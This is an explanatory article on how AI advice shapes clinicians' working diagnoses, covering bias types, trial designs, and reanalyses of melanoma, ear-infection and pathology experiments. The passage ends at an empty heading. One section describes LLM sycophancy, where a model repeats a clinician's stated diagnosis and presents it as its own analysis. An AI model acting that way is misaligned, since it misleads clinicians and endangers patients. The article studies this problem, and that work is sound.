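# AI Confirmation of Clinicians' Working Diagnoses in Randomized Studies

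## How clinicians reach a diagnosis and how studies test AI's influence on it

Diagnosis is the work of finding out which health problem explains a patient's symptoms. Clinicians usually begin with a working diagnosis, the explanation they currently favour, and act on it while revising it as results come in. Some working diagnoses are wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, cites estimates that diagnostic errors in the United States affect about 12 million adult outpatients each year and that about 795,000 people a year die or are permanently disabled as a result of such errors.

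Clinicians now often consult an AI system before settling on a diagnosis. They may use software that marks suspicious areas on a scan, or a large language model (LLM) such as ChatGPT, which answers written questions. If the clinician's working diagnosis is wrong, the AI's answer can expose the mistake, or it can repeat the mistake and appear to be a second opinion supporting it. Researchers have tested both outcomes in randomized trials and smaller experiments, nearly always with test cases instead of patients.

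### One patient, from complaint to diagnosis

The National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015) describes diagnosis as a cycle of gathering information, interpreting it and forming a working diagnosis, which the clinician repeats until the explanation seems good enough. In an invented example, a 61-year-old man with high blood pressure comes to an emergency department with sudden, severe chest pain. The cycle starts when a triage nurse, who sorts arrivals by urgency, types "chest pain, probably heart" into the record. The physician takes the man's history (he smokes, and his father had a heart attack at 60), examines him, and orders a heart tracing and a blood test for troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle. His troponin is slightly high.

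She now has a differential diagnosis, the ranked list of conditions that could explain his findings. Heart attack is at the top, followed by a blood clot in the lungs and then aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's largest artery. Heart attack is her working diagnosis. (The National Academies let that term cover the whole list as well. Most experiments with AI turn on the narrower sense, the one explanation the clinician is betting on.)

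She can treat him before she is certain, as long as she is confident enough to make a good decision. How confident she needs to be depends on the risks of treating and of waiting. The usual anti-clotting drugs could worsen the bleeding if the artery has torn, so she first checks whether a heart attack explains everything she has found. It does not explain why his blood pressure is 30 points lower in the left arm than in the right. A CT scan shows the tear, and the final diagnosis is aortic dissection.

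### Where the reasoning can go wrong

She reached the diagnosis because she went back to the arm. Many things could have stopped her, starting with the nurse's note. Anchoring means staying too close to a first judgment or piece of information when later evidence should change your mind. *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care* illustrates it with a dissection mistaken for a heart attack. In *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, Martínez and Martínez (2026) describe a triage label as a typical anchor in medicine, but note that an anchor need not be relevant, since even arbitrary numbers can pull people's estimates toward them.

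Confirmation bias acts later, affecting what the clinician looks for and how she interprets it. The physician would repeat the troponin test, which can only strengthen her case, and put off the scan that could overturn it. She would count the first troponin result as evidence of a heart attack even though a dissection can also raise troponin, and she would blame the odd blood pressure reading on a badly fitted cuff. Premature closure is accepting a diagnosis early and ending the search for alternatives too soon, so that she never measures the blood pressure in the other arm. These errors reinforce one another. In *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors*, anchoring was associated with premature closure and with delay in reaching the correct diagnosis, and the authors expected confirmation bias to be more likely when information arrives piece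 by piece, as it does on a ward.

Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, gave 58 medical students 12 written cases, some of which contained a prominent but misleading clue. In one case, the clue was that a man with cirrhosis had undergone surgery for prostate cancer five years earlier. The students' accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.27 without such a clue, 0.17 when it came at the end of the case and 0.11 when it came at the start. Students who met the clue early also read faster (0.44 seconds per word against 0.49), as would be expected if they had already settled on a diagnosis. The instructions urged students to work quickly and told them that first impressions are often correct, which may have enlarged the effect.

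Norman (2026), in *The stories the data can tell*, objects that to the student, the misleading clue is just another fact about the patient. A perfectly rational reasoner would also raise the probability of the disease it points to, and would also be wrong more often. This seems to explain the drop in accuracy, but it explains the faster reading less well. Norman also concedes that the clue's timing would not matter to a rational reasoner, though he considers the difference between early and late clues small. There are other reasons to be cautious about the word "bias". Sánchez concludes that gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic failure about as much as biases do, and Martínez and Martínez cite a study in which specialists in diagnostic error often disagreed about which biases a case contained.

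Automation bias occurs when a person accepts a machine's output without checking it enough. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) distinguish omission errors, in which people overlook a problem because the system failed to flag it, from commission errors, in which they follow a wrong recommendation.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user's stated view whether or not it is correct. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, link it to a common training method that favours the kinds of answer people score highly, since people tend to like agreement. In a medical conversation, sycophancy can lead to echoing (called content steering in some papers), in which the model repeats the clinician's diagnoses or plans and presents them as its own analysis.

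### What each kind of study can show

Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies of clinicians working with AI support. Two took place in real clinics. The others were surveys or laboratory simulations in which clinicians judged medical images, heart tracings or vignettes. A vignette is a written, filmed or simulated patient case used to test diagnosis. Researchers can use vignettes to give every participant the same patient with one detail changed, which would be unethical with a sick person.

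In a parallel-group randomized trial, researchers randomly assign each clinician to one of two groups and compare the groups' answers. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, assigned 25 physicians to use an LLM alongside their usual references and 25 to use the references alone. Because assignment was random, a difference between the groups too large to be due to chance must come from access to the LLM. A trial can only show the effect of what the researchers randomized, so this one estimates the average effect of having the tool. It cannot show which physicians began with a wrong working diagnosis, or how the model's reply affected it, because the physicians did not write one down before consulting the model. In the trial described in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*,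 every participant could consult AI advice, and chance decided whether some of it was wrong. That trial measures the effect of bad advice but does not show whether the tool helps overall.

The number of participants also matters more than the number of cases. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians completed 244 cases, but results from the same physician are more alike than results from different physicians, and the analysis has to account for that.

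In a before-and-after design, each clinician answers unaided, then sees the AI's answer and may revise their own. Researchers can count how many of each clinician's correct answers became wrong and how many wrong answers stayed wrong. Some studies add further steps. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians answered a second time after seeing the model's output and a third time after seeing its reasoning.

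Comparing clinicians' diagnoses before and after they see the AI's output does not isolate the AI's effect, because a second look at a hard case may improve or worsen a diagnosis even without AI. Separating these effects requires a control group that reconsiders the case without AI, and many studies have none. Writing down an initial diagnosis may also make clinicians more reluctant to abandon it, in which case the study design itself changes the behaviour being studied.

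In a reader study, clinicians, often radiologists or pathologists, interpret a fixed set of images whose correct answers the researchers already know, with and without AI. The term describes the task, so a reader study can overlap with either design. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 image patches, first alone and then with an AI estimate on the screen, after a two-week gap meant to let memories fade.

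A simulated reading experiment cleanly measures how readers' answers move towards the AI's. If the researchers randomize what the AI shows, the experiment also supports a causal claim. But the readers know that no patient's care depends on their answers, and the images may include far more disease, or far more AI errors, than they would see on a normal working day. Sánchez therefore treats these experiments as a source of hypotheses and gives more weight to trials in screening programmes.

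### Where the AI's error comes from

A false confirmation occurs when the clinician is wrong and the AI agrees. Rosbach and colleagues, who took the term from earlier work on ear infections, use it for one error reinforcing another. Researchers call it a false conflict when the clinician is right and the AI wrongly disagrees, and a true conflict when the clinician is wrong and the AI correctly disagrees. These labels depend only on who was right, so they don't distinguish between the very different ways the AI can go wrong in a false confirmation.

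In some studies, researchers plant the error by writing wrong advice in advance or editing a real model's output, then showing it to clinicians who believe it came from the AI. Of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, 12 used a simulated AI whose advice the researchers controlled. Planting errors permits randomization, so it gives the best evidence that wrong advice causes wrong diagnoses, but it doesn't show how often a real system errs or whether its errors would look as plausible as those a physician wrote for the study. A planted error may match what the clinician already thought, but researchers may have arranged that agreement.

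Alternatively, a real AI system can make the same mistake as the clinician after analysing the image or chart without access to her opinion, as in the experiment by Rosbach and colleagues. The overlap may not be pure chance, because findings that mislead a physician may also mislead a model, in which case shared errors will cluster in hard cases. This makes it harder to compare clinicians whose error the AI shared with clinicians whose error it contradicted. If the first group keeps its answers more often, the reason may be the AI's agreement, or the wrong diagnosis may have looked more convincing in those cases.

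In the remaining situation, the AI agrees because it was given the clinician's opinion. For example, a physician types that her patient is probably having a heart attack and asks for the model's assessment. The model ranks heart attack first, though it would have ranked dissection first from the facts alone. Only this kind of agreement is sycophantic confirmation. To detect it, researchers have to give the model the same case with and without the opinion and compare the answers. Everett and colleagues made a rough version of that comparison after noticing that their model's supposedly independent lists resembled what the physicians had typed. Agreement caused by missing information is easy to mistake for sycophancy. If the physician leaves the blood pressure difference out of her summary, the model may answer "heart attack" simply because it lacks the decisive fact.

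How much an AI's agreement should reassure a clinician depends on how the AI reached its answer. Suppose a physician thinks a heart attack is 60% likely, and an AI reading the chart alone answers "heart attack" in 80% of true heart attacks and 20% of similar-looking cases that are something else. The AI is then four times as likely to agree with her if she is right as if she is wrong. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, multiplies her odds of 3 to 2 by four, giving 6 to 1, or about 86%. If the features that mislead her also mislead the AI, so that it answers "heart attack" in half of the other cases, the multiplier falls to 1.6 and her estimate should rise only to about 71%. If the AI returns whatever diagnosis she types, it agrees whether she is right or wrong, so the multiplier is one and her estimate should stay at 60%. She cannot tell from the wording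 on the screen which of these systems she is using.

### Scores and correct diagnoses

Researchers also measure different outcomes. Jackson and colleagues found that most studies of performance measured accuracy, usually as the percentage of correct decisions. Many LLM trials instead grade the clinician's reasoning on a rubric. Goh and colleagues developed one worth 19 points per case, which Everett and colleagues reused. A physician earns up to three points for naming three plausible diagnoses, six for the findings that support them, six for the findings that count against them, two for the final diagnosis and two for the next steps.

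A participant who settles on the wrong final diagnosis, but lists the right one second and argues everything else well, loses one or two points and scores at least 89%. A participant who names the right disease and writes nothing else scores about 16%. An average of 75% on this rubric therefore does not mean that three in four patients were diagnosed correctly. This marking method is useful because it distinguishes a lucky guess from a well-argued answer, and because a 19-point score gives more information than a single right-or-wrong mark when a trial has few cases. But a change of a few points could come entirely from better lists of supporting evidence.

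The two measures can differ noticeably within one trial. In the *Automation Bias* trial, physicians who received sound advice averaged 84.9% on the rubric and put the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, while those who received advice with some planted errors averaged 73.3% on the rubric and put the correct diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases. A count of correct diagnoses also depends on how graders treat partly correct answers. When Goh and colleagues counted "partially correct" diagnoses as correct instead of as a middle category, the estimated odds ratio in favour of the LLM group rose from 1.4 to 1.9, though neither figure was statistically distinguishable from no effect. The students' score of 0.27 in the experiment by Al Essa and colleagues includes half marks for partly correct answers, so fewer than 27% of their diagnoses may have been fully correct.

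## How often clinicians keep a wrong diagnosis when the AI shares the error

It is easier to follow what becomes of a single mistaken answer when a question has only two possible answers than when answers earn partial marks. One such question is whether a dark spot on the skin is a melanoma, a cancer that can kill, or a nevus, an ordinary mole. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) asked clinicians, nearly all of them dermatologists, to judge magnified photographs of such spots, half of which were melanomas. Each clinician judged about 14 spots three times, first alone, then with an AI's diagnosis beside the picture, and finally with an added explanation that listed the features the AI had detected and outlined them on the picture. The readings were at least two weeks apart, and the researchers did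 not tell the clinicians that they were seeing the same spots again. The AI's diagnosis was based only on the picture, not the clinician's opinion, so any mistake they shared was one the AI had made independently.

Average accuracy was 66.2% on the first reading, 72.3% with the AI's diagnosis and 73.2% with the explanation added. These averages do not show whether the AI removed old errors or replaced some of them with new ones. Rosenbacke, Melhus and Stuckler raised this objection in *Nature Communications*, which had published the experiment, and Rosenbacke later expanded on it in a doctoral thesis, *Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025). Three of the original researchers, Wies, Hauser and Brinker, answered with a full count in *Reply to: False conflict and false confirmation errors* (2024).

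### Eight outcomes of one consultation

Wies and colleagues sorted 1,508 decisions by 109 clinicians into eight outcomes, based on whether the clinician's first answer was right, whether the AI's answer was right, and whether the clinician kept the first answer or changed it. To determine whether an answer changed, they compared each clinician's unaided answer with the one the same clinician gave on the third reading.

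| First answer | AI's answer | Situation | Kept the first answer | Changed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | True confirmation | 795 (ended right) | 58 (ended wrong) |
| Wrong | Right | True conflict | 160 (ended wrong) | 199 (ended right) |
| Right | Wrong | False conflict | 82 (ended right) | 64 (ended wrong) |
| Wrong | Wrong | False confirmation | 131 (ended wrong) | 19 (ended right) |

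Rosenbacke named three of the bad outcomes after the situations in which they occur: the false confirmation error, the false conflict error and the true conflict error. The grid comes from a 2021 study by Jussupow and colleagues, who called the shared mistake the worst case because the person deciding does not notice a problem. Wies and colleagues added a fourth error, abandoning a right answer that the AI also gave. They also wanted to count the four good outcomes, since the number of errors means little without the number of chances to make them.

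The grid is this simple only because the question has two possible answers, so if the clinician and the AI are both wrong about a spot, they must have given the same wrong answer. When there are more possible diagnoses, both can be wrong and still disagree. The emergency physician with the chest-pain patient could wrongly favour a heart attack while the AI wrongly favoured a blood clot in the lungs, and the disagreement might still lead her to reassess the patient.

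### What became of the wrong answers

The clinicians started with 509 wrong answers. The AI was also wrong on 150 of these, and the clinicians kept 131 (87%). The AI was right on the other 359, and the clinicians kept 160 (45%). Clinicians were about twice as likely to keep a wrong answer if the AI shared the error.

The number of right answers rose from 999 to 1,095, or from 66.2% to 72.6%. When the AI disagreed with them, clinicians corrected 199 wrong answers after correct advice and gave up 64 right answers after wrong advice. When the AI agreed, they lost 58 right answers and gained 19. By this count, the new errors from false conflicts cancelled about a third of the improvement from true conflicts, although Rosenbacke's thesis describes them as cancelling most of it.

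Of the 413 final errors, 131 (32%) were false confirmations. The largest category was clinicians overriding correct advice, with 160 errors (39%). Another 15% were false conflicts, and in the remaining 14%, clinicians abandoned a right answer even though the AI agreed with it.

The AI's agreement was still evidence that a clinician was right. The AI agreed with the clinician's first answer 1,003 times, and 853 (85%) of those answers were right, compared with 66% of first answers overall. It agreed with 85% of the right answers and 29% of the wrong ones, so by Bayes' rule its agreement should have multiplied a clinician's odds of being right by nearly three. If clinicians had kept every answer the AI agreed with, they would have been right in 853 of those cases, but they changed 77 answers and ended up right in 814. However, the AI also agreed with 150 wrong answers, and a clinician looking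 at the screen had no easy way to tell these from the right ones.

Clinicians were not much better at judging whether the AI was right to disagree. They gave way 55% of the time when it contradicted a wrong answer and 44% of the time when it contradicted a right one. Victor Rosenbacke's bachelor's thesis, *Why Better Information Does Not Ensure Better Decisions* (2026), concludes that conflict with the AI, rather than correctness, drove revision. The thesis analyses 4,905 dermatologist decisions made without AI, with AI and with explained AI. That is exactly the number that 109 people judging 15 pictures three times would produce, so the thesis almost certainly covers the same experiment and should not count as a second confirmation.

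*Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* (Prelaj, Miskovic and colleagues, 2026) applied the same eight-way grid to 20 physicians, who each predicted whether immunotherapy would control lung cancer in 10 real patients. The task was a forecast rather than a diagnosis, and the AI made its own errors from clinical and blood data. With the AI's help, the physicians' accuracy rose from 57% to 65%. They followed 74.5% of its correct suggestions, but lung specialists also followed 72.2% of the incorrect ones, and non-specialists 63.6%. With only 200 predictions, the difference between specialists and non-specialists could easily be chance. The similarity between the rates for correct and incorrect advice is harder to dismiss as chance, because the dermatologists showed the same pattern to a lesser degree.

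### Whether the AI's agreement kept the errors in place

Nobody randomized whether the AI agreed, so part of the gap between 87% and 45% may come from spots that were harder to diagnose rather than from false reassurance.

The clinicians' mistakes overlapped with the AI's more than chance would predict. Both were wrong in 150 of the 1,508 decisions, compared with about 100 expected if their mistakes were unrelated. Wies and colleagues treat the mistakes as independent because the clinicians answered before they saw any advice. But clinicians working alone were wrong 51% of the time when the AI was wrong and 30% of the time when it was right, so some of the spots were misleading to both.

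In the randomized simulation *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), the AI produced a suggestion in every consultation but displayed it to only one group of physicians. When the suggestion was wrong, physicians who saw it made the same error in 29 of 51 consultations (56.9%), compared with 19 of 47 (40.4%) for physicians who never saw it. Seeing the advice may well have added to the errors, though the difference was not statistically significant. The rate among physicians who never saw it suggests that most of the shared errors would have occurred anyway.

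An earlier melanoma experiment, however, suggests that the errors its dermatologists shared with the AI were not unusually tempting ones. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists' Accuracy* (Maron, Utikal and colleagues, 2020), 12 dermatologists each judged 100 images, first alone and later with the diagnosis of an image-reading AI, and rated their confidence before seeing any advice. If the shared errors had been unusually tempting, we would expect the dermatologists to have been more confident in them from the start. Their average confidence in a wrong answer was only slightly higher when the AI shared it (62.3%) than when it did not (60.8%). Twelve people are too few to settle the matter, and confidence is a crude measure of how misleading an image is.

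Another difficulty is that people do not always give the same answer twice. In the experiment by Chanda and colleagues, at least four weeks passed between the first reading and the third, and the screen did not show the earlier answer. Clinicians therefore "kept" an answer by giving it again, perhaps without remembering the first. Of 853 answers, 58 went from right to wrong although the AI had agreed with them, which is hard to explain as persuasion. Wies and colleagues suggest that unrealistic explanations may have put the clinicians off, which is possible, but ordinary inconsistency would also produce such changes. It may also account for the 19 shared mistakes that clinicians corrected, in which case few of those corrections came from noticing the AI's error.

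Maron and colleagues' design removes most of this noise because the dermatologists saw their own earlier answer beside the AI's diagnosis. On average, they abandoned none of the right answers that the AI shared. They kept 99% of the wrong answers that the AI shared and 54% of those it contradicted. This gap is slightly wider than in the later experiment, and false confirmations account for about three in ten final errors, close to the later figure. The dermatologists kept the shared mistakes even though the AI displayed its confidence, which averaged 36% on those mistakes and 75% where both were right. Seeing an earlier answer may encourage people to keep it, so 99% is probably an overestimate.

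Neither experiment included a group that reconsidered the case without AI, so two explanations fit the results. Agreement may stop clinicians from having second thoughts they would otherwise have had. Or agreement may have no effect, and the whole gap may arise because a correct AI leads clinicians to fix their mistakes while an AI that shares the mistake leaves them where they were. In that case, clinicians would miss a chance to be corrected but do no worse than they would have alone. The next section covers experiments that measured confidence after agreement, which are relevant to choosing between these explanations.

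Rosenbacke also argues for the first explanation using clinicians' ratings of their trust in the AI, given for each picture on a scale from 1 to 10. Clinicians changed only 2.3% of the wrong answers that the AI shared when they rated their trust above 8, and half when they rated it below 4. Trust need not have caused this difference, because clinicians gave the rating along with their final diagnosis, and somebody who has just decided that the AI is wrong will naturally report little trust in it. In Chanda and colleagues' data, average trust was 7.55 when the clinician's diagnosis matched the AI's and 4.8 when it did not, which I would expect even if trust had no influence on anybody's diagnosis. The low-trust pictures were also harder, as Rosenbacke points out, with unaided accuracy of 52.6% against 79.3% for the high-trust ones.

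### The best readers lost accuracy

Both sides of the exchange in *Nature Communications* accept that the AI did not help everyone. Wies and colleagues looked at the 15 clinicians who were more accurate than the AI, which scored 80.4%. These clinicians made 26 mistakes in 205 decisions without the AI and 38 with the AI and its explanations. Their accuracy fell from 87% to 81%, roughly the AI's accuracy on the images they saw.

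Readers who listen to an adviser who is right less often than they are will abandon more right answers than wrong ones. These readers lost 12 right answers after wrong advice from the AI and corrected only 7 wrong answers after right advice. They also lost 8 right answers that the AI had agreed with, which its advice cannot explain.

Luck can explain a fall in the best readers' accuracy. The researchers chose these readers by their score on about 14 pictures, then measured the change from that same score. Some people do well on a short test because they guessed well that day, and they will tend to score lower next time whatever the screen shows them. If all 109 clinicians had been equally skilled, each with a 66% chance of getting any picture right, about ten would still have scored above the AI's accuracy by chance. The real clinicians surely differed in skill, so the fall may be partly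 genuine, but we can't tell from the data how much of it is. The same effect would exaggerate the gain among the 20 weakest readers, whose accuracy rose from 47% to 64%.

The two sides disagree about the weakest readers. Rosenbacke and his co-authors wrote that the AI helped "stamp out" these readers' true conflict errors. Wies and colleagues reply that this group kept 52 of the 104 wrong answers that the AI contradicted, or 50%, compared with 45% for all clinicians. Wies and colleagues are right about the rate. The weakest readers gained the most because they had more mistakes to correct, and they were, if anything, slightly less willing to correct them. Their pictures may also have been harder, since different groups of clinicians saw different sets and the AI scored only 76% on theirs.

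A hospital could not easily use these findings to exempt its best readers from using the AI because, as Wies and colleagues note, a clinician's relative performance is not easy to see in ordinary practice.

### Ear infections and an AI built to be wrong

In Rosenbacke's own experiment, over two-thirds of the errors in the 330 diagnoses were false confirmations, twice the share in the melanoma data. Eleven physicians diagnosed recurrent ear infections in children, using data from earlier medical studies. For each child they gave a diagnosis, then saw an AI's advice, then saw an explanation of which facts about the child had influenced it, and they could revise their diagnosis after each step. They thought aloud throughout, and Rosenbacke interviewed them. Almost no physician changed a wrong diagnosis after the AI had agreed with it.

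The main reason for the difference is probably the AI. Rosenbacke deliberately set it up to be wrong 40% of the time, in order to watch how physicians respond to bad advice, whereas the melanoma AI was wrong about 20% of the time. An AI that errs more often has more opportunities to share a mistake. False confirmation errors made up 26% of all diagnoses, so the physicians ended up sharing roughly two in three of the AI's errors, and the two-thirds figure for errors as a whole says little about what a better system would do. (For the melanoma study the thesis gives a rate of 6.7% in one place and 9% in another. Wies and colleagues' count works out at 8.7%.)

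The sample was also very small, with eleven physicians making 30 diagnoses each. The researcher took part in the conversation, which Rosenbacke concedes may have changed how the physicians behaved. Committing to a diagnosis shortly before hearing the AI's may also have made them less willing to change their answers.

The interviews are still useful because they show how physicians reacted to the AI, which the counts cannot. Physicians worked hard to find out why the AI contradicted them, but when it agreed, they did not consider that it might be wrong. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, an eye-tracking study of 76 dermatologists, fits this account because the dermatologists fixated on more points when they and the AI disagreed. However, they also did so with complex lesions, where disagreement is more common, so complexity may explain some of the difference.

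### Whether agreement should settle the matter

Before the counts appeared, ethicists were already arguing about whether an AI could supply a second opinion, which in medicine has long meant another physician looking at the case independently. Kempt and Nagel proposed a "rule of disagreement", under which no further step is needed if the AI's diagnosis matches the physician's, but another human must look at the case if it differs substantially. Jongsma and Sand objected that agreement needs as much justification as disagreement, since the physician and the AI are both fallible. They want a second human opinion either way.

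Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *AI and XAI Second Opinion* (XAI means explainable AI, which gives reasons for its answers), argue that the dispute depends on how common false confirmation is. A rule that acts only on disagreement cannot catch errors that the clinician and the AI share. Their simulations suggest that false confirmation would be widespread in clinics even with accurate systems. According to the abstract, diagnostic accuracy falls "to between 5% and 30%", which would be worse than guessing on a two-way question. The thesis gives a loss of up to 30 percentage points, which is presumably what they meant. Even that would be a loss compared with some better arrangement, such as a colleague checking every case, because a mistake that the AI merely shares does not take the clinician below her unaided accuracy.

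The melanoma counts allow a rough test of Kempt and Nagel's rule, which would have sent 505 of the 1,508 decisions to a colleague. The clinician's first answer was wrong in 359 of those 505, or 71%. It was also wrong in 150 of the 1,003 decisions the rule would have let through. The rule therefore picks its cases well but still misses 29% of the clinicians' original mistakes. Because an independent AI's agreement is evidence that the clinician is right, the burden of proof is not quite as symmetrical as Jongsma and Sand suppose.

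Their rule would add those 1,003 cases to the colleague's work. Dermatologists were right only about half the time on pictures that the AI misjudged, so a colleague from the same pool would have contradicted at most about 75 of the 150 shared mistakes. Dermatologists were also wrong on 30% of the pictures that the AI judged correctly, so the colleague might have contradicted as many as 250 right answers. That could still be worthwhile if a false alarm leads only to a second look and a missed melanoma leads to a death. It would be much less attractive for a minor illness. Rosenbacke's position is closer to this than to either side of the dispute, since Rosenbacke argues in the thesis that the response to agreement should depend on the risk to the patient and the accuracy of the AI. The proportions would also be quite different in a clinic, because half the spots in the experiment were cancers.

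Rosenbacke and colleagues' most important recommendation is that physicians reach their own diagnosis before consulting the AI. They also recommend prompts that remind physicians of false confirmation, and critical engagement with the AI's explanations. Diagnosing first protects the physician's judgment from the AI's influence, but the AI's diagnosis also needs to be independent of the physician's. All the figures in the melanoma data come from a system that saw only the image. If an AI is given the physician's diagnosis along with the case and simply repeats it, a rule that acts only on disagreement will miss every mistake the physician makes.

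## How the AI's agreement changes clinicians' confidence and revisions

Clinicians in the melanoma experiment kept 87% of the wrong answers that the AI shared, but that figure does not show whether the AI's agreement led them to keep those answers or whether they would have kept them anyway. Suppose the AI agrees with the emergency physician who thinks her patient is probably having a heart attack. She may search less, for example by not measuring the blood pressure in the other arm, because the two opinions match. She may give the AI's opinion more weight than if it had suggested a dissection. She may also become more confident in her diagnosis without changing it.

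Extra confidence can change treatment even if the diagnosis stays the same. For example, a clinician may feel sure enough to give anti-clotting drugs without a scan. A researcher who counted only changed diagnoses would miss this effect.

Clinicians can reasonably become more confident when an independent AI agrees with them, since its agreement is evidence. Guidance from Health Education England, which oversaw training for the English health service, describes confirmation bias as uncritically accepting AI output that fits the clinician's intuition, potentially ignoring evidence that the AI deserves little reliance in that case. On this view, a rise in confidence is a mistake if it is larger than the AI's agreement justifies, which few experiments can measure.

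### What psychologists know about matching advice

*What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) reviews several older experiments on how people use advice. In a common set-up, participants estimate a number, see an adviser's estimate and then give a final answer. Schultze and colleagues found that advice close to the first estimate raised people's confidence even when it barely changed their answer, but this effect shrank and eventually vanished as the advice moved further from that estimate. Kappes and colleagues let participants adjust a wager on their own judgment after seeing a partner's. Agreement raised confidence more than disagreement lowered it, and participants considered the strength of the partner's opinion only when it confirmed their own.

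Yaniv and colleagues found that people also gain confidence from opinions that agree because they are redundant, while they discount independent opinions that conflict with one another. This is worrying for medicine because an AI that is misled by the same features as the clinician, or that has been told her diagnosis, is partly redundant too. People seem to treat AI advice much the same way. Vodrahalli and colleagues found that advice raised participants' certainty more when it matched their first judgment, and that people who heeded advice used it similarly whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or from their peers.

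### Pathologists estimating tumour cells

Rosbach and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in experts doing routine work. Pathologists often estimate by eye what percentage of the cells in a tissue sample are cancerous. The estimate matters because genetic tests can miss a mutation if the sample contains too little tumour DNA. Experts often disagree about the percentage, so advice could influence them.

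Of the 28 participants, 25 were pathologists, and more than half had over 15 years' experience. The AI was a real cell-detection model, trained on breast cancer images, that was accurate on about half the patches and made large errors on many of the others. The screen showed the AI's percentage beside one example each of a tumour cell and a non-tumour cell, and participants could switch on coloured dots marking every cell it detected. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5 after each estimate.

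A pathologist and an AI can both misjudge a percentage without giving the same number, so Rosbach and colleagues selected cases in which the final estimate was more than five points from the truth and the first estimate, the AI's estimate and the final estimate all erred in the same direction. These made up 216 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates. For each, they compared the gap between the first estimate and the AI's with the gap between the final estimate and the AI's. The slope was 0.61, meaning that for every ten points that had separated a pathologist from the AI, about six remained at the end. Final estimates were closer to the AI's when the first estimates had been closer to it, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of confirmation bias.

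### Whether closeness alone produces the result

A pathologist with no preference for agreeable advice would produce the same pattern. Call her first estimate E, the AI's estimate A and her final estimate F, and suppose she always moves a fixed share w of the way towards the AI:

F = E + w(A − E), so A − F = (1 − w)(A − E)

The remaining gap is always the same fraction of the original one. If w is 0.39, the slope is 0.61. Starting from 40%, she would answer 43.9% if the AI said 50%, ending 6.1 points from it, and 55.6% if the AI said 80%, ending 24.4 points from it. She has given the two pieces of advice exactly the same weight, and yet she ends up much closer to the advice that was near her own view. Somebody who ignored the AI would have a slope of 1, and somebody who copied it would have a slope of 0. The slope measures how far people moved. (As printed, the paper subtracts in opposite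 directions for the two gaps, which would make the slope negative for anybody who averages. The positive figure makes sense only if both gaps run the same way.)

The slope was also 0.52 among final estimates within five points of the truth, 0.64 among those with moderate errors and 0.49 among those with the largest errors, so its cause is not specific to errors.

Rosbach and colleagues recognised that fixed weights could explain the slope and added a second analysis to rule this out. They modelled the final estimate as a weighted mix of the pathologist's first estimate and the AI's, separately for cases where the two differed by at most 15 points and cases where they differed by more. A pathologist who used fixed weights would have the same weights in both groups.

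| | Estimates | Weight on own first estimate (standard error) | Weight on the AI's estimate (standard error) | Mean confidence, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI close to first estimate | 78 | 0.25 (0.15) | 0.60 (0.17) | 3.87 |
| AI far from first estimate | 139 | 0.47 (0.05) | 0.43 (0.06) | 3.24 |

The weights differ in the direction the researchers predicted, and fixed weights alone would not produce a real difference, but this one may be due to chance. The weights for close advice are imprecise because it is hard to tell which of two nearly equal numbers the final answer followed. The AI's weight is 0.17 higher for close advice, with a standard error of about 0.18 if the two groups are treated as separate samples. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about a third of the time. The evidence for a difference in the weights on the first estimate is only slightly stronger,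 at about 1.4 standard errors.

For the close group only, the researchers also limited the analysis to cases in which the AI was wrong and all three estimates erred in the same direction. This excluded cases in which a pathologist moved far enough from the AI to err on the other side, which could have inflated the apparent weight of close advice.

The gap in confidence is larger, at 0.63 points, as the psychological experiments would lead us to expect. However, the average for all 560 AI-assisted estimates was 3.64, so confidence was further below average after distant advice than it was above average after close advice. The two groups also contain different images, and a clear-looking patch may lead a pathologist both to feel sure and to give an estimate near the AI's. This result is a correlation, because the AI's agreement was not randomly assigned and the comparison does not subtract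 the confidence that participants reported when working alone.

### Hurried pathologists

Rosbach and colleagues randomized the order in which participants worked with and without time pressure, and which patches they saw under each condition. For half the patches, participants had a ten-second countdown, and the image blurred once three-quarters of the time had passed. Earlier research suggested that people in a hurry fall back on what they already believe, so the researchers expected time pressure to strengthen the confirmation effect.

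Reliance on the AI, measured as the fraction of the distance participants moved towards its estimate, rose from 0.49 without the countdown to 0.55 with it (p = 0.005). Average confidence hardly changed, from 3.65 to 3.63. The slope fell from 0.65 to 0.56, and the researchers concluded that time pressure had weakened confirmation bias, perhaps because automation bias had overtaken it.

If pathologists simply average their own estimates with the AI's, the higher reliance and the lower slope are the same finding. A slope of 0.65 means that they moved about 35% of the way to the AI's estimate, and a slope of 0.56 means that they moved about 44% of the way. The experiment gives good evidence that hurried pathologists lean more on the AI, which would help them when it is right and hurt them when it is wrong, but little reason to think that agreement mattered less to them. The pathologists were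 also hurried by having ten seconds per image, whereas in a real laboratory, as the researchers acknowledge, the pressure comes from the number of samples waiting.

### Trust in advice that fits the diagnosis

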